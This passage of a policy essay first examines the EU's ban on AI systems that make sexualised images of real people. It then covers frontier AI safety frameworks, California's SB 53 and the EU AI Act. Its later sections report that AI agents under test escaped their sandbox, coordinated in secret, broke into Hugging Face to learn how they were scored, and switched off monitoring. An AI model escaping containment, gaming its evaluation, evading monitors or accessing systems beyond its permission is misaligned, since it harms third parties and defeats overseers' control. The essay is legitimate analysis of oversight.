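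Breaking the ban carries the Act's highest maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but small companies face the lower of the two amounts. An app that exists only to undress people and has a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. The maximum fine is larger for companies like xAI, for which such images are a by-product, than for small businesses built on them. An order to take the app off the market would hurt the small business more, if the authority can find out who runs it.

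### How good the safeguards must be

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could take. The provider can remove explicit images from the training data and train the model to refuse. It can check each request before the model runs and each picture before the user sees it. It can also restrict certain uses, watch for abuse, and act on reports from victims. These measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

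The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Suppose a service makes 400,000 images a day, roughly Grok's rate in early January, and 1% of the requests are for something banned. Safeguards that stop 99% of those requests still let 40 images through every day. If they also wrongly refuse 2% of the other requests, they block nearly 8,000 lawful images a day. A stricter filter would stop more of the 40 but would also refuse more lawful images, such as medical illustrations and swimwear advertisements.

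Seck and Maier accepted that no safeguard can prevent every such image, but they objected to the draft ban because it didn't specify what safeguards would be enough. They wanted providers to describe how their safeguards work, and how well they work, in enough detail for independent technologists to test the claims. The final text requires that safeguards "demonstrably" work but does not require providers to publish the demonstration.

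Comparing a model with the state of the art is useful because an authority need not decide what failure rate is tolerable in the abstract if it can show that three competitors refuse requests the model fulfils. Reuters did this with a few journalists and 98 requests. But the comparison sets no minimum standard, so if every company's filters were poor, each could defend itself by pointing to the others. Testing safeguards against child sexual abuse material is harder, because making or possessing the images is normally a crime, even for testers.

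The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies had to comply before even a draft existed. Like the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices, these will not bind the courts. They would help most if they explained how to measure safeguards, for example with a standard set of requests and a limit on how many a provider's system may fulfil. The set would also have to be large enough, because a system that refuses 300 banned requests in a row could still fail 1% of the time, the rate at which 40 images a day got through in the example above.

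### Is the ban too narrow?

Many of the pictures that caused the scandal may still be legal to generate. Seck and Maier note that images of women in bikinis don't necessarily show intimate parts or sexual activity, and under Recital 12, partial nudity without either falls outside the ban. The ban would therefore not cover an unknown share of CCDH's three million images. The same may be true of some of the pictures of children, since EU criminal law generally requires sexual activity or a sexual focus on the genitals.

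The wording is narrow because a filter can detect an exposed breast with some consistency, but whether a picture of a clothed person is degrading depends on who made it, why, and what the person depicted thinks of it. A wider ban would also have caught virtual fitting rooms for swimwear and some satire. These are good reasons not to forbid all bikini pictures, but weaker reasons to let a chatbot make one from a stranger's photograph. Lawmakers could have required the depicted person's consent whenever a system removes clothing from a real photograph, whatever remains covered. That rule would have fitted the January abuse better than a list of body parts does.

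Seck and Maier also worry that companies verifying consent may have to collect identity documents from the people in sexual images, and that a leak of these documents would especially harm sex workers. The regulation's only safeguard is that the checks must comply with the GDPR. Companies that run general image generators can avoid the problem by refusing all requests for such images, so the risk falls mainly on people who make adult content lawfully for a living.

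Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new rules when it had not vigorously enforced the old ones. Her criticism is fair about X. If the Commission had required X to assess Grok before launching the editing feature, the company would have had to confront the predictable use of it to make sexualised images. But even perfect enforcement of the DSA would not reach the small sites, where much of the harm occurs.

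Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known to host deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women members. They confirmed that manipulated sexual images of only eight of these women, about 3% of the women members, were online at the time. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that combined the person's portrait or biography with a link to an undressing tool, which could lead strangers to make more such images. Others appeared only in leftover search results.

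Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have their own duties. They also criticise the EU for setting no fixed deadline for removal, when the United States and Britain now require platforms to take such images down within 48 hours. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used an existing law, the DSA, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how undressing apps reach people through their services and what they do to prevent it. Such pressure on distributors may achieve more against offshore apps than a €70,000 fine, because the apps lose customers if people can't find or install them.

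### Open models

Most of the safeguards in Recital 12 depend on the provider running the system. xAI can check every request to Grok, suspend an abusive user and quickly improve its filter. A developer can do none of this after releasing an open-weight image model, which anyone can download and run. Users can leave out the filters and retrain the model on explicit pictures, and the developer can't recall the copies.

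Open-source developers could fairly object that a strict ban would make them responsible for what strangers do with their models. The regulation partly addresses this concern. It doesn't forbid developing a model's capabilities, and a provider must guard only against misuse that requires no significant technical modification. A provider's duties after learning of a workaround also depend on how it released the system. Someone who retrains an open model to undress people in images and offers the result as an app becomes the provider of that app and is liable for it.

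The concession leaves victims exposed. Shultz and colleagues want enforcement to cover the misuse of open-weight models, but the person who retrains one may be anonymous or outside the EU, and the original developer may have complied fully. The ban also may not cover downloadable weights, because it applies to AI systems, and weights may not count as a system until somebody adds the software to run them.

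Requiring open models to be as controllable as Grok would amount to banning them, because nobody can meet that requirement. It is more realistic to require safeguards before release, when the developer still has full control. The developer can remove explicit images and pictures of children from the training data, then test whether the finished model can produce the banned material and how much retraining it takes to restore that ability. How much of this the law requires depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If the Commission's final guidelines treat an hour of retraining on an ordinary computer as significant, developers will have little legal reason to take these steps.

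## Frontier AI developers: from voluntary safety commitments to legal duties

The EU banned systems that make sexualised images of real people only after Grok had produced them in huge numbers. Governments can hardly wait for an engineered virus or an attack that shuts down hospitals before they act. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have therefore promised to look for dangerous abilities in advance and to hold a model back if they can't make it safe. These promises were voluntary at first, but California and the EU have since turned parts of them into law. The first serious test of the new rules is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems.

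### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published procedure for preventing severe harm from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. Most frameworks have four steps:

1. Name an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. Set a threshold, meaning a description of how capable a model must be before the ability becomes dangerous.
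3. Test each new model to see whether it has reached the threshold.
4. Apply the safeguards that the framework attaches to that threshold, or stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High level would make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create new ways to cause severe harm, so the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A group of employees reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide, but the board can reverse their decision.

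A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had rated earlier models no higher than High.

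OpenAI was right to act on the possibility that Astra was dangerous, even without proof. But its 2025 framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and called for development to halt until they were specified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already noted that the company had yet to work out its response. In August, OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring Astra's reasoning for risky actions, and paused only the activities that did not meet the new controls. The threshold worked as a warning, but OpenAI devised much of the response afterwards and chose a narrower pause than the framework's wording suggests. It has since released models under the Astra name.

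The threshold also contains words that careful testers could read differently, such as "many" and "hardened". Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI that can do AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

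### Scoring the companies

Three groups of researchers have tried to measure how seriously companies take their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government from 2023 onward. They wrote a scoring rubric for each promise and searched for public evidence that the companies had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

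These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and a company may score well for an excellent policy that it ignores. OpenAI ranked first in 2025, but the break-in of 2026 still happened.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or the level of capability at which they would stop development.

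The criteria may be hard on AI companies. Aircraft makers can use decades of accident data to set a tolerable failure rate, but AI developers have almost none. Even so, a company doesn't need this data to state when it will stop.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on both their documents and their conduct. The highest grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+. The grades depend heavily on who sits on the panel. All three groups had to rely mainly on what companies chose to disclose.

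Companies sometimes disclose their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and then lengthened the interval between tests to six months, which it said would avoid rushed testing. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic did not need any outsider's approval to make it.

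### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with a version without this unilateral commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outside experts will review some of these reports.

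Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training. The company also argued that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments.

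GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, defended the change with reservations, saying it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments a company wouldn't keep. It added that the result would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and how competitors reacted. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the new text, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone may have joined Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, because of the pledge. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision. It had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

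Both sides have a point, but the old pledge was never absolute. Earlier versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without such safeguards. The critics' argument about reliance is stronger, because competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to stop is valuable only if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive. Google also cited competition when it removed its weapons pledge in 2025.

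In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

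The delay shows that a company can slow down without being required to. The forecast shows how little one company achieves alone, as Anthropic had argued in February. But nobody could have compelled Anthropic to delay, or can compel it to extend the delay if the security work is unfinished in January.

### What SB 53 compels

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later training. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

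A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights, and how it manages risks from using models internally. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. These kinds of incident include help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

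The company must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

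The state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks these rules and seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.002% of that revenue.

The duty to follow the framework matters most because it makes a company's own commitments legally binding, but the company still decides what to commit to. SB 53 sets no threshold, requires no particular safeguard and never orders a company to stop. A developer that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and is then bound only by the weaker text. Anthropic's February rewrite could therefore have lawfully removed every safeguard that SB 53 doesn't require a framework to describe.

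Congress could replace this arrangement with stricter or looser rules. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports a Senate bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, and a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Neither had become law by early December.

### What the AI Act compels

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

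Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The details are in a code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter write a safety framework, give it to the AI Office, follow it, and report on each model before release. The code defines "undue delay" with reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed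 only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties and has to show by other means that it complies.

| | SB 53 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | Signatories of the code must give one to the AI Office and follow it |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
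| Enforcement | California's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

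The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out how inspections work. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and can require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors did. It can appoint independent experts after checking their recent contracts with AI companies. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine.

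These powers go far beyond anything in SB 53, and they let the Commission see more than the researchers who scored the companies could. It is less certain that the Commission has the capacity to use them. In the months before August, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. The office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, so it had little more than one safety specialist per company. It can also draw on a panel of 60 outside experts.

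### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had left their isolated environment during a test of their cybersecurity skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

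No one appears to have been hurt, but the incident is serious because the isolation, the monitoring, and the assumption that an agent under test stays within its task all failed together. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) adds that, according to outside experts, OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication between agents in May and let training continue. Anthropic had a similar incident during tests that summer, when one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

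OpenAI's 2025 framework was poorly suited to this. It concentrated on what malicious users could do with a model after release, and for models below the Critical level, it tied its main safeguards to release. These agents did their damage before release, without a malicious user.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and adding monitoring throughout development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

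In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described the new arrangements. Its frontier training has no live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Reviewers must approve a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These controls are more specific than those in the old framework, and an inspector could check the 35-second limit. That limit runs from the order, so it excludes the time someone takes to notice a problem.

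### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 14 October, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. The Commission has not announced a finding against either company.

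It may not have the power to make one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, saying the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He considers it a stretch to say that such an agent has been put into service.

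A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the Commission would not police the testing of models, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should have the power to act, but it doesn't show that the Act grants that power. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. The agents were operating in the real world when they were inside another company's servers, but they got there by accident, which doesn't fit that definition well.

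The Commission has a stronger legal basis for examining the companies' released models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in the EU, and must assess the risks of those models and keep them secure. The code they signed extends risk assessment to a model's whole life, including before release. One duty in the Act itself can also apply before training ends, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. The Commission could therefore ask how OpenAI contains its models in general, and treat the break-in as evidence about those practices.

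Timing is another obstacle to a fine for the break-in itself. The Commission's power to fine began 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and penalties don't normally apply to earlier conduct. The Commission would therefore have to show that a breach continued into August.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control. If the panel concludes that the most dangerous period now comes before release, legislators will probably have to amend the exemption. Some American states have moved in that direction. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law expressly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in both Illinois and California still start at deployment.

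### Did SB 53 cover the break-in?

SB 53 has no general exemption for testing, but it defines critical safety incidents narrowly, as four kinds of event. The first three are theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model resulting in death or injury. Nothing reported about Hugging Face meets these conditions. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

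OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation of their hacking skills, which differs from one designed to make them deceive OpenAI. A court could decide either way. A later episode fits the fourth kind better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

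The duty to follow a published framework is no easier to apply. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. An attorney general would have to show that the framework applied to the agents in the test, and then identify a promise in it that OpenAI broke.

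### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. As Boone describes it, the case rests on two older ideas, public nuisance and deception. Public nuisance traditionally covered conduct such as blocking a road or polluting a river, and lets the state act against a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangers the public and critical infrastructure by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He says the company was also deceptive, because it promised safety while training models that cheat on tasks, hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attack other companies. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

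Nuisance law is useful to the state because it has no exemption for testing and no threshold of 50 victims. A court can also order a defendant to remove the danger, which it can't do through SB 53's penalties. California courts have extended the doctrine to products before. In 2017 a state appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was harmful.

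However, the paint had poisoned children in thousands of homes, while the only known victim here is one company, which has worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. Bonta therefore has to persuade the court that a risk of future harm already interferes with the public's rights. If he succeeds, a judge will have to decide, without a technical standard, which safeguards are enough for a frontier model, much as the jury in the Benavides case had to decide what Autopilot should have done.

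OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The Anthropic incident supports his first point, but other companies' failures would be a weak defence to a nuisance claim. His second point matters more for the remedy, because a court may see less need to order changes that OpenAI has already made.

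Other authorities are investigating. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a nonprofit has sued under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. No court had ruled on the break-in by early December.

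The deception claim needs less new law, but Bonta has to find statements definite enough to be false, as the FTC did with Everalbum. OpenAI's openness since July could supply some of his evidence, because he cites the company's own reports about monitoring. Companies might respond by disclosing less. SB 53 limits how far they can do this, because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents. They can still write the frameworks too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach.
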